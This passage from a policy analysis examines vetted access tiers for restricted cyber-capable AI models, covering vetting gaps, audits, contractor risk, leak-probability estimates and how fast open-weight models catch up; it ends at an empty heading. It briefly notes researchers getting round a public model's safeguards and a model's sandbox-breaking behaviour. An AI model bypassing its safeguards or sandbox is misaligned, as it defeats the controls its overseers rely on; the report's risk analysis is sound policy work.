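Both companies define misuse partly by whether the user has permission. OpenAI counts security work as abuse if the user lacks authorisation or goes beyond it, and makes the user responsible for staying within the approved scope. The same exploit can therefore be legitimate or criminal depending on an agreement that the AI company is not part of.

The security company Secure.com notes in *What is a Cyber Verification Program (CVP)?* that a criminal and a tester working for a client can type nearly the same request. Checking who the user is helps when deciding whom to admit to the tier, but not inside it, where everyone has already passed the check.

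Anthropic requires companies that test their own systems, and government teams, to confirm when they apply that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Commercial testing firms must instead prove their professional standing, and they need separate approval before they work for clients. Anthropic also bans acts such as extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, along with any request that states a malicious purpose. It can remove a member who breaks these rules, but it cannot use them to determine whether Marlow's tester has permission this afternoon.

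The provider could ask testers for proof of the client's permission every time. A tester would register the client and the systems covered before starting, and software would compare later requests with that list. This would catch some misuse and force a dishonest tester to lie in writing. But clients often want their tests kept confidential, there may be no time for paperwork in an emergency, and the provider could not easily tell a real letter of authorisation from a forged one.

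A deeper problem is that many requests don't identify a victim. When Marlow's tester asks for an exploit against a brand of remote-access gateway, thousands of organisations may own that product, and one of them might be a paying client of Marlow's. Even a provider that knew every contract Marlow has signed might not be able to tell which network the exploit will reach.

Honest members also produce a lot of work that looks dangerous. Claims Journal reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, or more than 1,000 a day. Anthropic considers this an undercount because the survey covered only some partners. One criminal exploit would be very hard to pick out from so much legitimate work, just as a lie detector flags mostly innocent people when most of those tested are innocent.

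The recipient organisation is better placed than the provider to spot misuse. Marlow knows its current clients, which tester is on which job and what equipment each client runs. A manager who compared a sample of sessions with the job list might notice an exploit that no current client needed. The check would take some time and would work only if the manager were honest. Providers could require it and occasionally ask to see the results.

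OpenAI and Anthropic do not claim to have solved this. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, but considers wide access for defenders essential because attackers will use AI as well. Its product announcement quotes the technology chief of SpecterOps, a security firm, who reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished in under a day work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks. Product announcements tend to quote satisfied customers, but a control that interrupts every tester several times a day would still defeat much of the tier's purpose.

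### Promises without an audit

For many of Anthropic's security requirements, applicants formally state that they comply, and the published application process doesn't include an inspection. Acme Reporting Company deceived even the auditors who visited it, so a form alone offers little protection.

Anthropic's software counts seats, so it can detect a 76th user, and it won't activate a workspace that doesn't meet the required settings. Reviewers also want evidence of an applicant's work that they can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The gap is in the requirements that software can't easily observe, such as background checks, for which Anthropic has to take Marlow's word.

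An organisation also has to keep its promises after it joins. Each colleague whom an administrator adds must meet the tier's requirements, but a firm may check later testers less carefully than its first ones. OpenAI's terms partly address this by making it a breach to leave outdated information on the application form uncorrected, but OpenAI can act on a breach only if it finds out about it.

Auditing every member would be slow and expensive, particularly in the Defense tier, where Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Auditing a few at random each year, plus any that give odd answers, would be more practical. Even a small chance of having to produce the records would make a false statement riskier, and the random audits would show how common false statements are.

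### Contractors and products built on tier access

Each approved organisation has its own contractors, and the report that a contractor helped outsiders reach Mythos Preview shows the risk they can pose. Anthropic says that a company that relies on outside testers should have the testing firm submit its own application. This is a good rule because the testing firm then answers directly for its own people, but it doesn't clearly cover a freelancer who works inside a client's team for six months. The Red Team tier's device rule should at least prevent that freelancer from using a personal laptop, but the Defense tier has no equivalent rule.

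Products create a bigger opening, since they bring in people whom the provider has never vetted. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product that a member offers, and it distinguishes three kinds:

| Kind | What the customer gets | Applications in October | Applications in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the member's staff have reviewed | Open | Open |
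| Constrained product | Use of a tool, without directing the model or seeing its raw answers | Closed | Open for Defense Access, with data retention on |
| Unconstrained product | Anything else, such as a tool that takes the customer's own prompts | Closed | Closed |

Anthropic has begun with the arrangements that give strangers the least influence over the model. A member that wants approval to serve customers must describe who uses the product and how, name a security contact and have a company officer sign. Serving customers without it is grounds for removal.

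This staging is the companies' best reply to the worry about products, and it also helps detect resale. An approved service may legitimately run all day on many customers' systems, much as a rented seat does. Once Anthropic has a list of the accounts that should show this pattern, any other account that shows it is more suspicious. Anthropic also tells members to keep customer traffic in a separate workspace, so that one kind of use doesn't conceal the other.

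However, Anthropic aims to decide on a service or product in about a week, and a description on a form may not reveal how a tool behaves when a customer gives it unexpected input. The product's maker also has to check that customers own the code and systems they submit. Otherwise a customer could use a vulnerability scanner to find flaws in someone else's software. Customers of a constrained product don't see the model's raw answers, but a clear enough report on an unfixed flaw could still be useful to an attacker.

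OpenAI also offers this route. According to Pipeline, approved partners may use Daybreak models in security products, managed services and client work, with safeguards such as identity checks and a defined scope for each test. OpenAI describes the partner programme as a controlled rollout, in which its engineers help partners build and validate a product before launch.

One partner, the security company Darktrace, plans to put the models inside tools that it manages. Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program* describes limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and Darktrace's customers will have no direct access to the model. This design protects against a dishonest customer but not against a dishonest Darktrace engineer, who would have access to the model and could see many customers' weaknesses. A partner of this kind therefore needs stricter internal controls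 than a firm that tests only its own network.

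## How likely is a leak from a tier of a given size?

Suppose an access tier has 5,000 members. If they leak at the same rate as Americans with security clearances, the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year is about 0.5%. If they leak at the same rate as people who build hacking tools for governments, it is between 18% and 49%. The chance of a leak through an organisation's logins or suppliers is harder to estimate, because only one well-documented case exists.

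### The model

Suppose that each of N people has the same chance, p, of leaking in a year, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. Each person stays honest with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay honest with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one leaks is the remainder:

chance of an insider leak = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, a tier of 100 people has a 1% chance of a leak that year, a tier of 5,000 has a 39% chance and a tier of 20,000 has an 86% chance. Multiplying the number of people by each person's chance of leaking gives the average number of leakers a year, which is 0.5 for the tier of 5,000.

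Stolen logins need a separate term, because they depend on an organisation's security more than on anyone's honesty. If each of M organisations has an average of c such leaks a year, and the leaks happen independently, the chance of a year without one is e^(−cM), where e is about 2.718. The two terms combine as follows:

chance of any leak = 1 − (1 − p)^N × e^(−cM)

This example has 200 organisations with 25 people each, roughly the size of Project Glasswing in June if every member filled its seats in the Specialized tier.

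Real tiers may have far fewer people per organisation. OpenAI reported in September that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, each organisation or workspace had fewer than five users on average.

### Comparing members with spies

Over 69 years, Herbig lists 209 Americans who spied or tried to, or about three a year. If the cleared population is assumed to be 3 million, that is roughly one per million people a year. At that rate, a tier of 5,000 would have about a 0.5% chance of an insider leak each year.

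The 3 million is a rough guess at an average over seven decades. The government began counting clearances systematically only in 2010, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. According to ClearanceJobs, about 5.5 million people were eligible for access in early fiscal 2026, but only 2.2 to 2.4 million have had access in recent years. The 209 are also only a rough match for the cleared population, since 62 of them had no clearance when they began.

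The table gives some stricter comparisons. Its figure for the Top Secret population, over 1.4 million, comes from the Federation of American Scientists (2012). Each row after the second uses a single recent head count for all 26 years of cases.

| Spies counted | Population | Rate per million a year | Yearly chance for 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 209 | 3 million, assumed | 1.0 | 0.5% |
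| 138 with a clearance at the start | 3 million, assumed | 0.7 | 0.3% |
| 37 with a clearance who began in 1990–2015 | 5.5 million eligible | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| The same 37 | 2.3 million with access | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| 26 with Top Secret clearance who began in 1990–2015 | 1.4 million with Top Secret clearance | 0.7 | 0.4% |

The estimate stays between 0.1% and 0.5% throughout. Even restricting it to people with Top Secret clearances, who should have more valuable secrets, makes little difference.

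A published rate for a much broader group, foreign-born people in the United States, is similar, but most of them never handle anything a spy would want, so it is weak evidence about people who do. The Cato Institute (2021) estimated that about one in 2.2 million of them committed an espionage-related crime each year and was discovered, which gives 0.2% a year for a group of 5,000.

### Comparing members with tool builders

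Many cleared people know only secrets that would be hard to sell. A tester in one of the upper AI tiers can produce exploits, which brokers openly buy. People who build hacking tools for governments are therefore a closer comparison for these testers than cleared people in general.

US courts have convicted at least four such insiders in about ten years. Peter Williams sold Trenchant's exploits, and Joshua Schulte gave the CIA's hacking tools to WikiLeaks. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, and Nghia Pho, an NSA developer, kept classified material at home.

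Nobody publishes the number of people who do this work. If it is 10,000, four cases in ten years is a rate of 40 per million people a year, and a tier of 5,000 has an 18% chance of a leak in a given year. If it is 3,000, the rate is 133 per million and the chance is 49%. Both head counts are assumptions, and the evidence doesn't strongly favor either.

The number of cases is also debatable, because prosecutors did not accuse Martin or Pho of giving the material to anyone. Counting only Schulte and Williams lowers the two estimates to 10% and 28%. With only four cases, a 95% range for the yearly chance would run from 5% to 40% even if the workforce were known to be exactly 10,000.

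### Why the comparison group matters so much

The tool-builder rates are 40 to 133 times the spy rate. Part of that gap is probably real, because tool builders have something valuable that is easy to copy. But part of it is selection bias, because tool builders attract attention when some of them become notorious thieves. Picking the occupation with the worst scandals from a hundred small ones would produce a high rate even if all hundred were equally risky.

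The spy rate, by contrast, understates the risk from the few people with valuable secrets, because its denominator includes millions with little to sell.

An access tier also includes people who do different kinds of work. Many Glasswing members maintain important software and want its flaws fixed, and a bank engineer who checks patches has less in common with Williams than a professional exploit writer does. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 people write exploits and leak at the tool-builder rate, while the other 4,500 leak at the spy rate. The chance of at least one leak is 2% with the larger workforce estimate and 7% with the smaller one.

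For a mostly defensive tier, a few per cent a year seems a more sensible guess for the chance of a leak than 0.5% or 49%. The figure should be higher for a tier made up entirely of penetration testers. The available data can't determine either figure.

### Leak rates from exposed secrets

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated how often people reveal secrets, to test whether large conspiracies could stay hidden. The estimate used three scandals that insiders exposed: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and flawed forensic work at the FBI.

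For each scandal he took the number of people involved and the years before exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least 50%. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, gives about four leaks per million people a year. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives 245. For a group of 5,000 people, the formula gives a yearly chance of a leak of 2% at the PRISM rate and 71% at the FBI rate.

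Grimes's own equation gives 2% and 51%. He first calculates the chance that at least one of N people leaks in a year, then treats that chance as the average number of exposures a year. The average can therefore never exceed one, which caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 63%, however many people know the secret. This makes little difference at the low rate but a substantial one at the high rate. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) later fixed the equations for groups that change in size but left the results for groups of constant size unchanged.

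His sample includes only three secrets that came out and none that stayed hidden, which biases his leak rates upward. He also counted the entire NSA workforce as knowing about PRISM, which lowers the rate for that case.

Differences in motive are a bigger obstacle to using these figures. Edward Snowden and the other two whistleblowers wanted to expose conduct they thought was wrong. A tester who sells an exploit doesn't have that motive, and a tester who objects to a client's conduct can complain without leaking anything the model produced. Grimes's 60-fold spread is still a useful warning, because one researcher got it by applying one method to just three cases.

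Published figures on stolen accounts are even less help here. The Okta research described earlier counted infected machines and working tokens, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many accounts were at risk and for how long.

### Leaks through organisations

Estimating the second term means dividing the number of incidents by the time during which organisations had access. One organisation with access for a year is one organisation-year. Anthropic's Mythos programme had about 50 partners in April and May 2026 and about 200 from June to November:

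50 × 2/12 + 200 × 6/12 = about 108 organisation-years

The Mythos Preview incident is the only well-documented leak in that time. One leak in 108 organisation-years is equivalent to 1.8 leaks a year across 200 organisations, which gives an 84% chance of at least one leak in a year.

However, a single event is very weak evidence about a rate. The 95% range runs from about 0.05 leaks a year (one every 20 years or so) to about 10 a year (nearly one a month). There would have been only a 2.5% chance of seeing any leak in the period at the lower rate, and only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none at the higher rate.

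Adding the insider term changes the total most when the organisational rate is low:

| Insider comparison | 0.05 organisational leaks a year | 1.8 a year | 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 5% | 84% | Almost certain |
| 10,000 tool builders | 22% | 87% | Almost certain |
| 3,000 tool builders | 51% | 92% | Almost certain |

These are the chances of any leak, however small, so a group that plays with a model for two weeks counts the same as one that steals a hundred exploits.

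### The leak that came through a supplier

The leak reportedly came through a member of the group who worked for a supplier, which SiliconANGLE describes as a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. This makes the case closer to insider misuse at a supplier than to the theft of a login. Multiplying the rate by 200 organisations assumes instead that the partners caused the leak.

If so, the partners had no known leaks in 108 organisation-years, which gives a 95% range of zero to about seven leaks a year for 200 partners. The supplier's leak belongs in a third term, which depends on the provider's own contractors and hardly at all on the number of customers. One such leak in eight months gives Anthropic a rate of 1.5 a year, with a range from 0.04 to 8.

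The number of organisation-years is also uncertain. Leaving out the whole June suspension would reduce it by about ten. The 150 additional partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access, so some probably started later than June 2.

However, counting newer members would lower the leak rate if there were no more leaks, because they would add organisation-years. Anthropic was still adding Glasswing members in August, and in October it opened Mythos access to applicants in every tier. It hasn't said how many joined, and the figure of 108 doesn't include them.

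Including OpenAI's programme would lower the estimate much further. If 2,000 Daybreak organisations had access from September to November, they add 500 organisation-years. No leak from them has become public. One leak in 608 organisation-years gives 0.3 leaks a year for a tier of 200, with a range from 0.01 to 2. But some of the 2,000 are workspaces rather than separate organisations, and many may have only Blue access. The absence of public reports is also only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

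### A possible second incident

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported, citing one unnamed person, that the June export controls were partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Fortune (2026) notes that the government's evidence was unclear and that Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

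FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, put the chance that a China-linked entity actually obtained meaningful access at roughly 20%. Its analysis focuses on SK Telecom, a South Korean company that joined Glasswing about a week before the suspension. SK Telecom denied any improper connection to China, and its known ties there, including a past joint venture with China Unicom, were mostly old or small.

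If the suspicion about SK Telecom were correct, the failure would have been in Anthropic's decision to approve the company, and no login would have been stolen. A hardware key would not prevent that kind of leak, which calls for better checks on ownership.

The table shows how the estimate for 200 organisations changes with the number of incidents one accepts. A third incident might be the alleged resale of the unannounced Oceanus model, which is also unconfirmed.

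| Incidents counted in 108 organisation-years | Leaks a year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None, if the supplier's leak doesn't count | 0 | 0 to 7 |
| One | 1.8 | 0.05 to 10 |
| Two | 3.7 | 0.4 to 13 |
| Three | 5.5 | 1.1 to 16 |

Giving the China report a weight of 20% brings the count to 1.2 incidents, or 2.2 leaks a year. This change is small compared with the range of uncertainty around a single incident. Additional incidents move the lower end of that range most. With one incident, leaks could still be very rare, but with three, a rate below one a year would be hard to believe.

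### Undetected cases

Every insider rate above counts only people who were caught. Herbig expects there are more cases that the authorities have not uncovered or not made public. If investigators find one spy in ten, the true rate is ten times higher, and the chance of a leak from a tier of 5,000 rises from 0.5% to 5%. If they find one in 100, the chance rises to 40%.

For 10,000 tool builders, the same adjustment raises the chance of a leak from 18% to 86% if only one in ten cases is detected. A detection rate that low is hard to rule out, because a careful seller leaves few traces and a buyer has good reason to stay quiet. It would mean that about 40 people in a workforce of 10,000 had stolen tools over the decade, which is high but not absurd.

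### Leaks that are not independent

Grimes's model also assumes that people leak independently of one another, as does his *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Real leakers often work together, like the 22 people in Herbig's records who relied on an accomplice's access. Counting each of them and their accomplice as one leak reduces the total from 209 to at most 187, and the example tier's yearly chance of a leak from 0.5% to 0.45%.

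Grouping among leakers can matter more at higher rates. An 18% chance of at least one leak in a year corresponds to an average of 0.2 leakers a year. If leakers always came in pairs from the same firm, there would be an average of 0.1 pairs a year, and the chance of at least one leak would fall to about 10%. The average number of leakers would stay the same, but any year with a leak would involve at least two people who could cover for each other.

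Organisations also share suppliers and login systems. One flaw in a widely used login service could expose dozens of tier members on the same day, while most years might pass without such an event. The formula would then overstate the chance of any leak in a year and understate how many organisations a leak affects.

### Pay and motive

The chance that a person leaks presumably depends on what they can earn. Some Chinese relay services offer ordinary access at a 90% discount. At that rate, a tester who rented out an account that used $2,000 of computing a month would make $200, which is poor pay for risking a career. Restricted access should sell for more, but nobody has published a reliable price.

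An exploit can bring in far more. Williams's first contract was for about $240,000. Two tiers of equal size could therefore have very different risks if only one lets its members write exploits. This is another reason to estimate p separately for each tier.

Some of the spies in Herbig's study acted out of loyalty to another country, so a provider that assumes people leak only for money would miss cases like theirs.

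### What seat caps change

With the number of organisations fixed at 200, the insider term depends heavily on how many seats each one fills. The table compares Anthropic's caps of 25 and 75 seats with an average of five per organisation, which is near the top of the range OpenAI's figures suggest.

| People per organisation | Total people | Spy rate | 10,000 tool builders | 3,000 tool builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
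| 5 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 4% | 12% |
| 25 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 18% | 49% |
| 75 | 15,000 | 1.5% | 45% | 86% |

Shrinking a tier from 75 people to 25 cuts the average number of leakers by two-thirds. When the rate is high, the chance of at least one leak falls by a smaller proportion, from 86% to 49% in the last column, because in many of the years when the larger tier had a leaker, it would have had more than one.

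The table's estimates hold only if the people who lose their seats are as risky as those who keep them. If a cap forced a firm to choose, it would probably keep its most skilled exploit writers and the director who assigns seats. Those may be the people with the most to sell, so the cap could reduce risk by less than estimated. A cap also wouldn't reduce the risk from a contractor at the provider.

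### What providers would have to publish

Anthropic and OpenAI could narrow these ranges without naming any customers. Much of the uncertainty is about numbers they already have or could easily collect.

| Figure for each tier | How it would help |
|---|---|
| People and organisations with active access each month | Replaces the assumed 5,000 people and 108 organisation-years |
| Confirmed leaks, including those found internally | Removes the dependence on journalists and sources |
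| The route of each leak: insider, stolen login, resale, supplier or wrongful admission | Puts each leak in the right term |
| How each leak came to light, and after how long | Gives some idea of how many escape notice |
| People at suppliers who can reach restricted models | Allows a separate rate for suppliers |
| Results of random audits | Measures misuse that alarms miss |

Shared definitions would matter as much as the numbers. If one company counts a borrowed password as a leak and another doesn't, their rates will differ because of their definitions, as the State and Commerce departments' inspection results do.

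Even with perfect reporting, measuring the insider rate would take a long time. If a tier has no insider leaks over some number of person-years, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below three divided by that number. A tier of 5,000 would need about four and a half years without a leak (22,500 person-years) to rule out the higher tool-builder rate, 15 years to rule out the lower one, and 600 years to show that its members are as trustworthy as cleared Americans appear to be.

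The rate of organisational leaks should become clear sooner, if they are as common as the Mythos Preview case suggests. Ten recorded leaks would narrow the 95% range to between about half and twice the best estimate. A single tier of 200 organisations with 1.8 leaks a year would need more than five years to record ten. Providers with 2,000 organisations between them could reach ten in about six months by pooling their records.

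Random audits would give some information immediately. If a provider examined 300 randomly chosen seats and found no misuse, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of seats were being misused, assuming the audit would catch all misuse. If the audit would catch only half of it, the limit rises to 2%, so a tier of 5,000 could still have up to 100 dishonest members. An audit of that size could rule out widespread resale, but it would probably miss a lone seller.

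## How much harm does a leak do, and does it argue for smaller tiers?

A leak from a verified access tier adds to the danger only if it lets the thief do something they couldn't do before. A gang that could already break into a hospital with a free model gains little from a stolen account. In December 2026, British government testers found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, attacked simulated company networks about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had limited to vetted partners six months earlier. But restricted models were far better at writing exploits when testers last compared them with an open-weight model on the same test, in July.

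### What a thief could use instead

The easiest alternative to a stolen account is the guarded public model. When Anthropic tested the June models, Fable 5 performed about as well on hacking tasks as its weaker stand-in, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits.

Later public models closed part of that gap. Anthropic says Opus 5 got better at finding flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also let any user search source code for flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, although Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. A stolen account in an upper tier therefore helps a thief more with exploiting flaws than with finding them.

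A thief could also try to get round the public model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Doing so gives access to more capability as public models improve. On a hacking test called CyScenarioBench, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, an older model that only vetted users could reach. The newest vetted model, Mythos 5.2, scored 76.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so the gap between their models means little.

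Open-weight models are the alternative that no provider can withdraw. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, in July. CAISI (2026) compared it with leading US models that had their safeguards switched off, so the US models are a fair stand-in for vetted access. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports the December results, and Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs.

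| Test | Models without safeguards | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, July: exploits that run the attacker's code | Leading US models: 20 of 41 on average | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, July: steps completed in a 32-step attack | Leading US models: 28.5 on average | Kimi K3: 17 |
| Doing Life, December: complete attacks | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced, December: complete attacks | Mythos 5: 0 of 10 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 of 10 |
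| Zero Energy, December: complete attacks | Mythos 5: 0 of 12 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 0 of 12 |

All except ExploitBench are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. In Doing Life, the model starts inside a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. In the advanced version, it starts outside, with no login and only a vulnerable website to attack. Zero Energy has no known way in, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every completed run, so the best closed models are still clearly ahead of Kimi.

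Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it. A successful run cost about $42. An attacker who succeeds three times in ten would pay about $140 per success, including failed attempts, if every attempt cost the same.

### Why the scores need care

The December runs are too few to rank the two models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The ranges also had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so both models would probably do worse against a company with a competent security team.

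More importantly for a tier that unlocks exploits, the December tests did not cover exploit development. The only recent evidence of Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at it comes from Moonshot. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved 81% of tasks on an in-house test of exploiting real flaws, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3. A version trained without Moonshot's cuts to hacking material solved 90.5%. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7%.

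That 81% is not comparable with the ExploitBench results. Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, and the model receives the source code, a short hint and three attempts (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed models. Kimi K3's scores on the two tests, 33.3% and 32.2%, are close only by coincidence, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and the model never produced a complete exploit there. Leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

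Tests that are too easy or too hard can also hide a real gap between models. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in exploit development barely showed on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. Two models that both fail on Zero Energy could also differ in ability.

### How long the lead lasts

Open-weight models trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The December results fit that estimate. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on June 9, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights almost five months later, on November 4. But Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which the first partners received on April 7. Counting from April, vetted users had a model with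 roughly this level of ability for seven months before anyone could download one.

Mythos 5.2 was released on November 9. If the lag holds, an open-weight model will match it between March and June 2027. That seems a reasonable working estimate for network attacks. The lead in exploit writing could be longer, and nobody has shown that the estimate applies to biology.

The lag also depends on what a few companies choose to release. Moonshot removed hacking material from training so that its open model would not extend what freely available models can do, but this lowered the model's score by only 9.5 percentage points. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability. Such decisions could lengthen the lag by weeks or months, but a less cautious company could undo their effect.

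Leaked access to a tier does not become less harmful as old models lose their lead, because members keep receiving new ones. Someone who stole a Mythos 5 login in June would have had a better model by November if the login still worked. Stolen outputs, however, do not improve after the theft.

### An account for three weeks, or an exploit for good

Suppose a criminal gang can break into one company a month with an open-weight model and three a month with a restricted one. Using the restricted model through a stolen account for 20 days would add about 1.3 break-ins. Once open-weight models improve enough for the gang to manage 2.5 a month, the same 20 days would add only 0.3.

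Free models also limit the harm from a stolen exploit. If the exploit works for 200 days, but anyone could make it with a free model after 150, the theft accounts for at most 150 days of use. This assumes that someone would use a free model to find exploits in the same software. If the product is obscure, perhaps nobody would, and the theft would then account for all 200 days.

Even brief access can be enough for a thief if it comes soon after a security patch, because the patch shows what was wrong with the old version. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos, working from patches, crashed the system with 18 of 21 kernel flaws and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It also built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. Most attacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched, so an afternoon with a stolen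 account after a major software update could be worth more to a criminal than two weeks with no such update.

Many criminals don't need exploits, however. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a Verizon study in which attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 20% of breaches, by abusing credentials in 22% and by phishing in 16%. A gang that succeeds with fake login pages may have little use for a better exploit. Leaked access should matter most to groups that need to enter a particular, well-defended target, and those groups are also the most likely to stay hidden.

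### Ten thousand unfixed flaws

Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2, and the records of those not yet fixed are themselves a target. How many the software's makers have fixed since is not public, and Anthropic gave no figure in June. The best available numbers cover only Firefox. Pesoli and colleagues cite Mozilla's report that Mythos identified 271 bugs for Firefox 150, 180 of them high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. It could work that fast because it already had staff and automated systems that a volunteer maintaining a small open-source library lacks.

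The size of the stock depends on how quickly flaws arrive and how long each one waits:

unfixed flaws = flaws found per month × average months until a fix

More than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months is roughly 5,000 a month. If that rate held and fixes took three months on average, the number of unfixed serious flaws would level off at about 15,000, or at about 5,000 if fixes took one month. The fix times are invented, and the later survey that counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities suggests that the rate has risen.

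A thief at one partner would get only some of the flaws found. If 50 partners held 10,000 flaws between them, each would have an average of 200, mostly in its own code. A thief could get more from places that collect findings from many partners, such as the provider's stored conversations or a firm hired to check the reports. Deleting findings once a fix is out would shrink these collections without removing any members from the tier, but it would also destroy evidence that an investigator might want.

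Most of the flaws are also worth much less than a finished exploit. Pesoli and colleagues distinguish between suspected flaws, confirmed flaws, exploitable flaws and chains of exploits that work reliably against a real target. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for Chrome zero-days, but only for exclusive, working attacks. If 100 of the 10,000 flaws could become dependable attacks, a thief would still have to work out which ones, though a capable model makes that easier. Even one such attack can do serious harm, as EternalBlue did.

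### The case for few members

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Toh and Jain argue that access should narrow as capability rises. They would reserve the most capable systems for vetted organisations with a legitimate need, record every use, and have public bodies rather than developers set the rules. They do not propose how many members that tier should have.

Part of the case for a small tier is that fewer people means fewer who might betray trust. This applies to insiders at member organisations, if each is about equally risky, but not to the provider's own contractors, the reported route of the Mythos Preview leak.

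Smaller tiers also allow closer checks. A provider with 20 members could visit each of them and read a good sample of their sessions, which would be very expensive with 2,000. Defenders of large tiers can object to longer background checks on the grounds that nobody has shown that deeper vetting predicts who will leak. That objection doesn't apply to inspections, because checking whether a firm's director can read and copy every tester's work doesn't require predicting anyone's behaviour. Such inspections are also much easier to do properly at 20 firms than at 2,000.

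Toh and Jain give the most importance to control after release, which a provider keeps over a hosted model but loses over published weights. They are right, but this is an argument against publishing weights rather than for smaller tiers. A provider can close accounts in a tier of 100,000 people just as it can in a tier of 100, if it notices which ones to close.

### The case for many

Anthropic and OpenAI favour wider access for vetted defenders. Moonshot goes further and argues that open access helps teams audit old code that rarely gets a security review. Pesoli and colleagues support open-weight models because, they argue, defenders cannot safely depend on a few providers for price, access and independence.

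They share the premise that defenders outside a tier go without help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates from the leading models. The best reply is that defenders can now get help without a seat. Public Claude models can search source code for flaws, and Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches, now runs on Mythos 5.2. A software maker can get much of the benefit of a seat this way. A hospital that runs other companies' software has no source code to scan and may need a penetration tester with full access, but the tester can hold the seat instead of the hospital.

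As free models catch up with a restricted one, a leak of the restricted model does less extra harm, but membership in the tier also brings less benefit, because a defender who was refused access can download a free model. Supporters of broad access often argue that rivals will catch up anyway, and Anthropic made a version of this argument in June, when it expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. The argument helps their case less than they think, since it reduces the value of broad access along with the risk.

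The remaining argument is about timing. AISI describes the lag between closed and free models as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can fix things before attackers have similar tools. An organisation that spends five months of access patching gains a great deal, while one that joins in the fifth month gains almost nothing. A provider should therefore admit useful defenders early, and it has little reason to guard an old model once free ones equal it. Mythos 5 may be close to that point for network attacks. To find out whether the same is true for exploits, someone would first have to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench.

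Supporters of broad access also assume that more members would make software safer. Pesoli and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt this, even though they want capable models to spread. Finding flaws now takes little effort, but the number of people who review and ship fixes has not grown to match, especially in open source. A thousand new members who only report flaws could lengthen the review queue and leave more flaws unfixed. Anthropic responds that many partners now also use the model to write patches. That helps, but someone still has to review and release each patch.

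### What doubling a tier would have to achieve

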